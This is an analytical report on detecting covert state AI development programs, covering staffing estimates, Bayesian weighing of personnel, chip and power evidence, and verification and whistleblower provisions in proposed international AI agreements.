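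### The Manhattan Project and today's AI teams

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. That figure includes administrators and soldiers as well as researchers, but by the usual breakdown about 84,500 were construction workers and 40,500 operated the plants. The project needed these two groups mainly to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, in factories that did not exist when it began. An AI program also needs large facilities, but companies have already built many of them, and a state could take over or rent part of one.

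| Group | People | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | Nearly 129,000 | All workers, including builders and soldiers |
| Top AI companies combined | About 5,000 | Technical staff, estimated mostly from author lists |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 | Credited contributors |
| GPT-5 | 470 | Credited contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | Credited contributors |
| DeepSeek in early 2025 | About 130 | Employees |
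| DeepSeek's first five papers | 31 | People who signed all five |

Author lists and payrolls count different people. DeepSeek credited 199 people on one model at about the time it reportedly had 130 employees. Both numbers can be right, because an author list covers everyone who contributed over the life of a project, including people who have since left, while a payroll covers only current employees. OpenAI, by contrast, credited 470 people on GPT-5 but employs thousands, many of whom sell products or support customers. A covert program could do without the sales staff, but it would need guards and security investigators, who do not appear on any model's author list.

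DeepSeek is the most useful comparison for a small program. With the methods of early 2025, one or two hundred people were enough to build a model that alarmed American competitors. They could read other laboratories' published research and use computing power their parent company had already bought. A covert program could have both advantages too.

### How far recruits would have to move

A modern program might not need to move most of its staff to a closed town, as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos. A report by RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for AI models, the highest meant to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. The report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that even this level would impose extreme isolation only on small groups working directly with the most advanced models. Most of a laboratory's work does not require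 access to a leading model's full weights.

Letting researchers stay where they are also makes it easier to recruit them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota. This applies mainly to countries where researchers can refuse to move. A government that can order them to relocate may do so, and the relocation will leave a clearer trace.

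Security checks would also leave traces in the United States. A standard background investigation can take months or years, and investigators may interview the applicant's friends and relatives. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might be unable to clear many of them. An observer looking for a secret American program could therefore concentrate on a shorter list of researchers who are likely to pass.

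### A program inside a known company

If a state places a program inside an existing AI company, the last term of the formula can fall close to zero even for famous researchers, because they keep their jobs and homes and many have already stopped publishing.

Many AI researchers expect companies to keep their most useful systems to themselves anyway. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a system would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies have limited computing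 power and may prefer to use it for their own research.

The sample was small and partly self-selected, since only some of the 182 people the team invited took part. Some participants also disagreed, including a start-up founder who thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because laboratories must keep raising money and showing revenue. Others mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Those pressures would be weaker on a government-funded team. Participants generally took "internal" to mean withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies, so a state could be using a company's unreleased system without any change visible to outsiders.

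Even invited outsiders can reveal only part of what they find. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An observer with only papers and job advertisements will know much less than METR did.

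One weakness of a program inside a company is that colleagues outside it may notice that a team has moved behind a locked door or stopped discussing its work at lunch, and those colleagues can leave for a rival at any time.

### Recruits who never published

A program can also be hard to detect because observers weren't tracking most of the people it hired. If it hires 100 people and a fifth of them were being tracked, at most 20 tracked researchers will stop publishing as a result. An increase of that size can occur by chance about one year in 50.

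But a program staffed entirely by unknown people would probably be slower. Scher describes the skills needed to advance the frontier as rare, and people mostly acquire them by working on large training runs, which few organizations can afford. New graduates need someone to teach them. The Shenzhen chip project had about 100 recent graduates, but it also had the ASML veterans, working under false names. An observer might therefore learn more by watching the few dozen people who could lead and train such a team than by tracking thousands of possible recruits. The observer could still miss experienced engineers, who may have spent ten years keeping large computing clusters running without publishing a paper.

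### How much research AI systems already do

AI systems reduce the need for staff more directly, by doing some of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing estimates of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimates as a way to tell the public more about a process it cannot see. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

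Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the working time it would take people, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, also includes Anthropic's statement that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

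It does not follow that Anthropic could do the same research with 26 percent fewer people, because people still have to supervise Claude. If *a* is the share of work that AI leads and *s* is the share of the original human time that supervision still takes, then

people needed = original team × (1 − a + a × s)

If supervising AI on a task takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, a team of 200 could shrink to about 158 with AI leading 26 percent of the work, or to 56 with AI leading 90 percent. But Anthropic's estimate does not include a value for this fraction, *s*, and a team also has to cover every skill that AI lacks. If ten such skills are essential and nobody has more than one, the team needs at least ten people, however much of the other work AI does.

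OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the share of tasks that agents finish after the company's researchers hand them over, along with agent use and the number of experiments. According to The Rundown AI, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

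These percentages cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. The mix of tasks changed during the period, and researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit agents. Results also differ greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

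In a project of ten such tasks, an agent with a 46 percent success rate would on average fail at five or six, and someone would have to notice and repair the failures. One expert might manage that for ten tasks, but whether the same expert could do it for a thousand depends on how hard the failures are to find. The success rate doesn't measure that, so it doesn't directly show how many people a project needs.

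OpenAI's closest estimate of team size comes from a survey of 101 people. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to leading agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents would be worth about 100 without them. But this is an opinion about modest cuts to existing teams, so it cannot show whether six people with agents could replace 100.

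People also still make most of the important decisions. An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that high-level planning made up very little of agents' output, and that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents may not need this help for much longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched human researchers' judgment about the next step at difficult points 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

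METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. According to a summary by Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A covert program in late 2026 could therefore probably use AI to work faster or with a smaller staff, but it would still need skilled researchers.

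### When only computing power is needed

Scher argues that the need for human experts may disappear. Most AI research now takes both experts and computing power, but once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only computing power. A state could then run more copies of a system instead of recruiting more specialists, who might be traced through their colleagues, publication records or passports.

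A program that recruits nobody from a cohort cannot cause anyone in it to stop publishing. Silence from the cohort would then be equally likely with or without a program, a likelihood ratio of 1, and continued publication would not be evidence against one.

The computing power might also be hard to find. Scher's figure, that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s, comes from a July 2025 study by Peter Barnett. Eight H100s fit in a single server and are less than a thousandth of the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect. The corresponding figure for total computation was around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform in about four days.

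Barnett's result covers only individual innovations that worked well enough for Meta or DeepSeek to adopt, so it leaves out the computing power used on ideas that other researchers tried and abandoned. The other half of the innovations took more computing power. Training a whole model takes still more, and Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for the largest version of Llama 3. A small hidden site could therefore produce useful methods without being able to build a leading model from them.

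By writing "only compute", Scher also assumes that the state already has an AI system able to do the research. Scher acknowledges elsewhere that a violator would need such a system's weights as well as unmonitored chips. The state would have to steal the weights, find a capable enough open-weight model or build its own. If it builds its own, the early stages still require people, and an observer may have a few years to notice them. Companies have not reached the point Scher describes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor as a possible result of current trends, given enough computing power, but adds "We are not there yet."

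### Testing at scale, and the people who might talk

Small experiments can mislead researchers, which limits how far a small program can get. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A team with eight chips might discard an idea that would have worked on 10,000, or spend a year on one that would not. Testing ideas at that scale requires a larger site, which is easier to detect. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. Nobody has publicly established how severe that limit is, and researchers who have modeled it disagree.

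A larger site also needs more people to build it, connect it to a power supply, replace failed parts and guard the doors, though few of them would be AI researchers. Secrecy requires more staff too. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency required two people to approve sensitive decisions and monitored employees for unusual behavior. AI Frontiers describes people as the most likely source of leaks in any secure project.

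The effect of head count on leaks is easy to calculate if everyone is equally likely to talk. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of revealing the program to an outsider. Then

probability of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people who know. For 5,000 people the probability is over 99 percent, for 200 it is 18 percent, and for 20 it is 2 percent. Over five years, the last two rise to 63 and 10 percent. Real people are not equally likely to talk. A small group of believers may be safer than the formula suggests, and a group with one resentful member much less safe. Whistleblower schemes aim to raise each person's chance of coming forward.

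A leak informs only those who receive it. The Manhattan Project was so large that a leak was almost certain. Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, yet news of the bombing of Hiroshima astounded the German physicists at Farm Hall.

Guards, electricians and data-center technicians will make up a larger share of any covert program's staff if AI takes over more of the research. They seldom publish papers or speak at conferences, so a cohort drawn from AI research would not include them. An observer would have to look for them in job advertisements, building contracts and local gossip, where they would be hard to tell apart from the staff of an ordinary data center.

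## Combining weak indicators into a judgment

An observer may notice that a group has stopped publishing, then see a new travel rule, then hear that some of the group have moved. Bayes' rule lets the observer update the odds of a covert program after each item by multiplying them by that item's likelihood ratio. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA tests of this method. The analysts judged only how much more likely each new item was under one hypothesis than under the other, and a computer did the multiplication. Some psychologists had found that people are better at judging single items than at combining a whole file of evidence.

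### An invented case

In a hypothetical country, twelve specialists in training large models work at several universities, and an observer wants to know whether the state has recruited them for a covert program. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The observer starts with a base rate of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19.

The group's publications then fall sharply. The observer puts the probability of this at 0.6 if there is a program and 0.3 if there is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A few months later, the government announces that all AI researchers need permission to go abroad. A state with a covert program is only slightly more likely to make such a broad rule, so the observer gives it a ratio of 1.2. Finally, reliable evidence shows that several of the twelve have moved to one site, whose owner and purpose nobody has disclosed. The observer considers this ten times as likely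 with a program as without one.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new item | Odds | Probability of a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Fall in publications | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Broad travel rule | 1.2 | 2.4 to 19 | 11% |
| Move to one undisclosed site | 10 | 24 to 19 | 56% |

Most of the increase comes from the move, which alone would have raised the estimate from 5 to 34 percent. The papers and the travel rule together would have raised it to only 11 percent.

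If the twelve had kept publishing normally, the probability of that observation would have been 0.4 with a program and 0.7 without one. The ratio of about 0.57 would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about 2.9 percent. This lower estimate would become less reliable with time, since Zlotnick points out that evidence about a policy loses value as governments make new decisions. For example, a state could start recruiting the week after the observer finished counting papers.

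The ratio of 10 also depends on the move having really happened. Suppose the observer has only one informant's word for it. The informant would report a real move 90 percent of the time, but would also report one 10 percent of the time when there had been none. If such a move has a probability of 0.5 with a program and 0.05 without one, then

probability of the report with a program = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

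probability of the report without a program = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

The ratio drops to about 3.6, and the final estimate is 31 percent instead of 56. Real moves of this kind are so rare that, without a program, most reports of them would be false.

False reports may also be getting harder to recognize. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) warns that informants can give a language model their colleagues' names and an organization's structure and get back plausible intelligence to sell. Published contributor lists already provide such names in the AI field.

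### Counting one cause twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent of each other under each hypothesis, and often they aren't. If a ministry orders everyone in a sensitive field to stop publishing and traveling, that one order causes both the silence and the missed conferences. An observer who gives each a ratio of 2 and multiplies them gets 4, which raises 5 percent to 17 percent. But if the silent researchers always miss the conferences too, their absence adds no evidence, so the combined ratio should stay at 2 and the estimate at 9.5 percent. With five effects of the same order, the observer would get a ratio of 32 and an estimate of 63 percent.

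Splitting "no covert program" into more specific explanations makes this mistake easier to avoid. Zlotnick describes the same problem with warnings of war. By the time a large power moves troops to a small neighbor's border, its threats have already made it obvious that something is happening. The only peaceful explanation left may be that it is applying pressure, which would also involve moving troops, so the troop movement hardly changes the odds of an invasion.

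In the invented case, the observer might split the remaining 95 percent into a 19 percent chance of a security clampdown on ordinary research and a 76 percent chance that nothing unusual is happening. If silence has a probability of 0.7 under a clampdown and 0.2 when nothing unusual is happening, the weighted average is still 0.3.

| Explanation | At the start | Probability of silence | After the silence | After many traces that fit a program and a clampdown equally well |
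|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert program | 5% | 0.6 | 9.5% | 18% |
| Security clampdown | 19% | 0.7 | 42% | 82% |
| Nothing unusual | 76% | 0.2 | 48% | Almost 0% |

Missed conferences and deleted web pages can show that something unusual is happening. But however many of them the observer collects, they can't raise the probability of a program above about 18 percent, because a clampdown explains them just as well and was more probable to begin with. To go higher, the observer needs evidence that a clampdown would seldom produce, such as the move to an undisclosed site.

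### Searching many groups and choosing a baseline late

Observers will rarely watch only one group. If they screen 20 independent groups with a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent.

Now suppose the test would detect a real program 60 percent of the time. The observer would have reported any group the test flagged, so the evidence to weigh is that it flagged at least one of the 20 groups for going quiet. The chance of that is 85 percent if one group has a program and 64 percent if none does. The ratio is therefore about 1.3, which raises the estimated probability of a program from 5 percent to only 6.5 percent. An observer who looks only at the flagged group might instead divide 0.6 by the false-alarm rate of 0.05, get a ratio of 12 and wrongly raise the estimate to 39 percent.

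A stricter test reduces false positives but misses more real programs. If each of the 20 groups has only a 0.25 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one falls to about 5 percent. Alternatively, the observer can keep the looser test and check the flagged group against new data, preferably something other than another year of publication counts.

The choice of baseline can create an alarm even when there is only one group. A group might publish 40, 44, 36, 56 and 44 papers in five successive years, then 38. Compared with the five-year average of 44, output has fallen by 14 percent, and the Poisson model used for publication counts produces a total that low about one year in five. An analyst who has already noticed the decline might instead compare it with the year of 56 papers, on the grounds that the group was then at full strength. The fall is then 32 percent, and chance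 would produce it less than one year in 100. The analyst may believe that 56 is the fair comparison and still be wrong. The simplest protection is to write down, before looking at the new figures, the baseline, the list of researchers and the size of drop that will count as an indicator.

### What each explanation predicts next

Heuer's method of comparing explanations in a table makes the analyst ask what ought to be visible if each one were true. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends trying to disprove explanations instead of collecting support for a favorite, then listing future events that would show the conclusion was wrong. For the twelve researchers, the list might look like this:

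| Explanation | What the observer should see over the next year or two |
|---|---|
| Covert program | Students change supervisors; no product or investors appear; unexplained equipment goes to the new site |
| Security clampdown | Researchers in neighboring subjects also go quiet, but most stay in their usual offices |
| New company | Job advertisements, investors and eventually patents |
| Publishing delay | Papers appear with old submission dates |

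An observer learns little from a new battery company's patents alone, but patents naming eight of the twelve would nearly settle the matter in favor of a commercial explanation. The table also shows why a search for investors should come first: it takes little effort and distinguishes a company from a covert program, which another count of papers would not do.

Deception is a difficult hypothesis to test in such a table. Heuer advises analysts not to reject it merely because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave none. That is sound advice, but if an observer can explain away every patent and investor as a decoy, no evidence could disprove the hypothesis. It should go into the table with a probability and a list of what the deception would require, such as a fake company website, which is easy to produce, or three years of fake customers, which is much harder.

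Heuer's method has not done well in tests. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four tribes a fictional prisoner belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics. Half had just learned the method and had to use it. Compared with the untrained half, they were slightly better at recognizing which facts were useful but slightly less accurate about the tribe.

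One reason may be that the version of the method the British analysts learned adds up only the evidence against each explanation. An explanation that strongly fits four facts and strongly conflicts with one therefore ranks below an explanation that barely fits anything but conflicts only mildly. The method also has no step for base rates, so in the invented case an analyst would start by treating a covert program and an ordinary publishing delay as equally likely.

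The experiment is an incomplete test because it supplied all four possible answers, whereas real analysts must come up with their own. Its participants also averaged only 14 months on the job. It still seems reasonable to use Heuer's table to list the possible explanations and then weigh them with Bayes' rule.

Arithmetic did improve the British analysts' estimates. Many had given probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent. When Mandel and colleagues corrected this and then averaged several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61 percent. An agency could easily do the same with its estimates of a covert program.

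### Evidence about chips, power and people who know

Once all the remaining explanations predict the same papers and the same absences, more personnel evidence does little to distinguish them. The observer should then look for evidence that commercial secrecy or a travel rule would not produce.

Missing chips are one possible indicator. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million. That would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips is far more than a covert program would need to do serious work.

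Electricity use can show more specifically where a program is located. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. The observer in the invented case, whose estimate is 11 percent before hearing of any move, might check the country's grid for an unexplained load of that size. Suppose the probability of finding one is 0.7 if there is a program and 0.1 if there is not. Finding one would raise the estimate to 47 percent, and finding nothing would lower it to 4 percent. Few searches of publication records could change the estimate that much in both directions.

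The calculation applies only to a large program that draws power from the ordinary grid. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors like those on aircraft carriers could power a hidden site.

Satellite images can help check a suspicious building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a data center's capacity from its cooling equipment, including the number of fans on each unit. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that the real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. Such an estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a large data center from a warehouse, but not to determine how advanced the work inside could be.

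A person inside the program could reveal things that photographs cannot show. Mulligan thinks some AI researchers might talk because they have doubts about their work, including fears that AI could threaten human survival. But intelligence officers may not recognize the value of what they hear without some basic training in AI. Scher adds that financial records could show someone renting chips or paying new staff, and argues that even an unreliable signal can be useful if it prompts a closer look.

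A different kind of evidence can still be weak. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* refers to evidence that China's military wants advanced American-designed chips. Both this demand and the military's open hiring of AI staff would be expected with or without a covert program.

### Who could estimate the ratios

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 in the example were invented, and a real observer would need better ones. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a problem where such probabilities could be estimated from data. Twelve of the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s in support of the American Constitution, could have been written by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. For a study published in 1963, statisticians counted how often each man used words such as "upon" and "whilst" in writing known to be his. From these counts they calculated a likelihood ratio for each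 word, and by combining the ratios they attributed all twelve papers to Madison.

Nobody has a comparable set of confirmed covert AI programs. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is easier to estimate, because it is the probability of seeing the same evidence when there is no program. A bibliometrics team could take 200 similar university groups and count how many had an equally sharp fall in publications over the same length of time. If 60 did, the estimate is 0.3. A few of those groups might have been doing secret work, which would make the figure slightly too high, but it would be much better than a guess.

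Estimates of how likely a secret AI program is to produce a given indicator have to come from judgment and from other kinds of secret program. Physicists in several countries withheld papers on fission during the Second World War, but a few cases from the 1940s can't establish how often an AI program would stop its staff from publishing in 2026. Governments can get better evidence from their own classified programs. An agency that knows which of its country's mathematicians went into secret work could check how their publishing and conference attendance changed, and how many of them an outside observer would have missed. Few governments would publish the result. Academics could instead ask former security officials to plan a hypothetical covert program and list the traces they would expect it to leave.

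Zlotnick suggests replaying past crises, with analysts assigning ratios to the evidence as people understood it at the time. He also explains that tests on current events take a long time because in most weeks nothing changes, so a forecaster who always predicts no surprise will have an excellent record until a surprise occurs. The same would be true of someone who always denied that there was a covert AI program.

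Until better data exist, giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. If the probability of a fall in publications is 0.4 to 0.8 with a program and 0.2 to 0.4 without one, the ratio of the two could be as low as 1 or as high as 4. The observer who started at 5 percent should therefore report a range of 5 to 17 percent. Critics of the CIA's experiments objected that analysts would never agree on exact numbers. Zlotnick replied that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but their disagreement is harder to see.

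### The costs of a false alarm and a miss

A probability of 56 percent doesn't tell a government what to do. The standard rule, which *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026) applies to hidden radio signals, also takes account of the cost of each mistake. If correct decisions cost nothing, a government should act when

likelihood ratio > (probability of no program ÷ probability of a program) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

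where the probabilities are those from before the evidence came in. With a 5 percent base rate, the first fraction is 19. The cost ratios below are as invented as the rest of the case.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Combined likelihood ratio needed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check patents and company records | One-twentieth | 0.95 | 5% |
| Divert satellites and informants | One-fifth | 3.8 | 17% |
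| Accuse the other government publicly | Equal | 19 | 50% |
| Start a crash program in reply | Three times | 57 | 75% |

The fall in publications and the travel rule have a combined ratio of 2.4, which justifies only checks that take little effort. Reliable evidence of the move raises the ratio to 24, which is enough to justify an accusation but not a crash program. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still disagree about how to respond, because they weigh the downsides of each response differently.

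Starting a crash program by mistake is risky because the other side will react to it. Zlotnick separates evidence that reflects a government's policy from events that may change it, such as President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. A race against an imagined rival may also change policy. If one country rushes to match a program that doesn't exist, the other may see the rush and start a real one. The first country's analysts would then find the program they had predicted and conclude that they had been right.

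Planning for a rival can also make the rival seem more real. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, reports that CIA analysts who worked through a detailed scenario for an unlikely event usually took it a little more seriously afterward. A team that spends six months describing a secret Chinese laboratory, down to its staffing and power supply, should expect its estimate to rise a little without any new evidence.

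False alarms can also harm individual researchers. The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to counter economic espionage rather than find covert programs, but its investigators relied on much the same traces, including co-authors, affiliations and foreign talent programs. According to Marine Corps Times, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. About 30 percent of the initiative's 77 cases involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist not of Chinese descent, who had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment program.

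Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Marine Corps Times that investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. Software can repeat these errors. A House committee's AI-assisted report of September 2025 named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one. The Pentagon now plans to screen its more than 27,000 academic research awards with automated tools, after an inspector found that it had too few staff to check them. A tool that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the awards would flag about 270 harmless ones. If 50 awards were real problems and the tool caught 45 of them, about six out of seven flags would be mistakes.

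Nationality is an even weaker indicator. If a covert program recruited 20 of 10,000 Chinese-born AI researchers in the United States, suspecting all of them would be wrong in 99.8 percent of cases. The suspicion might also drive some of them to move to China, where an observer could mistake their arrival for state recruitment.

The harm from missing a secret program depends on how large it can become before anyone notices. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could secretly divert, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if the two countries agreed to slow AI development. Its 80 percent range, in a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total. A program of that size would probably fall behind if everyone else kept developing AI at full speed. It would be far more dangerous if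 the others had stopped, or if its researchers had found a method that needed much less computing power.

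## What personnel evidence could do in an international agreement

An international agreement to halt frontier AI development would make it weaker evidence of a secret program when researchers stop publishing. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans research likely to bring about superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task). Member states would have to prevent banned research on their territory, and could not fund it, teach it or publish it. Specialists who obeyed would therefore stop publishing on the subject, just as they would if they had joined a covert program.

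If a ban silences 98 percent of both groups, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and no longer helps to tell them apart.

A new paper on a banned subject would be strong evidence of a violation, but a covert program would be unlikely to publish one. Scher expects monitoring of public research, like the IAEA's reading of nuclear papers, to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for instance out of conviction.

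An observer would learn more from what researchers do next. The draft agreement permits AI research for uses such as medical diagnosis, climate modeling and drug discovery, so someone who gives up frontier research should soon have a new employer and workplace, and perhaps papers on a new subject. Suppose inspectors can confirm the job and workplace of 95 percent of compliant researchers but only 40 percent of a covert program's recruits. A failed check is then 12 times as likely for a recruit as for a compliant researcher (a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05). But checks would also fail for 250 of every 5,000 compliant researchers, so a failed check justifies little more than further questions.

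Under a ban, a company could also no longer claim that it was hiding frontier research to protect trade secrets, because the research itself would be illegal. It could still keep its permitted work confidential. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total frontier research effort to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

### Four proposals for watching people

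Scher and Thiergart include "tracking of relevant personnel" in a long list of ways to find AI computing power. They want countries to confirm that experts in frontier AI, chip design and chip fabrication are not helping a covert national project. They include chip experts because a country would find it very hard to build its own advanced chip industry without them. If several of these experts disappeared, that might give years of warning before untracked chips became available.

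The short entry leaves open who would do the tracking and how. Scher and Thiergart give more detail on interviews, which international inspectors would hold in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. They also propose reporting channels for whistleblowers that could withstand intense state surveillance. They rate both measures as highly feasible within a year, meaning they see no major technical obstacle. But the ratings assume that governments worldwide are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

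Baker and colleagues give people a larger role. Their plan has six largely independent ways of checking compliance, and three of them rely on the workforce: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Published lists of core contributors to such projects range from 85 names for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 712 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers.

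Besides a telephone line, a whistleblower program of this kind would give employees confidential access to some of their employer's claims to inspectors, so they could spot false ones. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to cut off contact between them. Interviews, by contrast, are meant to catch people who unintentionally reveal something, for example by contradicting a colleague.

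Baker and colleagues say these methods are simple and available at short notice, but their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They treat open-source intelligence, which presumably includes papers and job advertisements, only as a supplement because a violator could evade it.

Insiders could also protect the technical checks by exposing attempts to sabotage them. If AI chips contained a device that reported how their owners used them, a state might try to plant a flaw in the design. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing a finished chip design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. The attempt would therefore involve more people who could reveal it.

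Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is the only one of the four proposals written as treaty text. Article IX would require each country to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in fields close to the banned ones, explains the rules and imposes penalties. American and Chinese interviewers would question people who used to do restricted research or now work in a neighboring field. A joint technical body would coordinate the interviews, and inspectors would monitor the researchers' employment. The United States and China would place auditors inside selected organizations, such as former AI laboratories.

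Article X covers whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. Members may not interfere with one another's technical intelligence-gathering, such as satellite photography, or conceal activities from it. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort, but they are less hopeful about detecting a few researchers who use ordinary computers to develop a different kind of AI.

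Scher's later paper lists 28 measures without tying them to one treaty. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and Scher ranks them by a rough weighing of costs and benefits, with whistleblowers first, interviews in the middle and sting operations last. In a sting, an investigator might pose as a recruiter for a secret program to see who accepts. Other measures, for organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, include resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and sealed offices where researchers may not bring their own devices. Five or more employees from different divisions might also sign regular statements that they know of no banned research. This would be inexpensive but, as Scher concedes, useless against a highly competent violator.

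| Proposal | People covered | Who collects the information | What would raise suspicion | Feasibility, according to its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of relevant personnel | Experts in frontier AI, chip design and chip fabrication | International inspectors for interviews; nobody named for tracking | Work on a covert national project | High within a year for interviews and whistleblowing, given strong political will |
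| Six-part verification plan | Staff of projects that use thousands of AI chips | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Insiders' reports, contradictory answers, intelligence findings | Ready soon, but reliability unclear |
| Draft agreement | Former restricted researchers and people in neighboring fields | An agency in each country, American and Chinese interviewers, a joint technical body | Credible information about banned research, hidden chips or false declarations | Good for large efforts, doubtful for small ones |
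| List of 28 measures | People whose skills, resources or current work would let them do banned research | An international authority and national intelligence agencies | Banned research after the cutoff date, unexplained hiring or chip rental | Straightforward for interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence |

The draft agreement doesn't define how long an absence must last, or how many people must be missing, before anyone investigates. Without such a rule, two countries could disagree about whether the same absence warrants an investigation.

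A precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The center paid for research, so scientists had a reason to report where they were and what they were working on. An AI agreement that put thousands of specialists out of work could use the same incentive. Researchers who wanted a grant would supply much of the information that inspectors would otherwise have to find.

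### Interviews and inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But representatives of the inspected state sit in the room, and they may object to questions they consider irrelevant. Employees who wanted to report a violation would have to do it in front of their own government.

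The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

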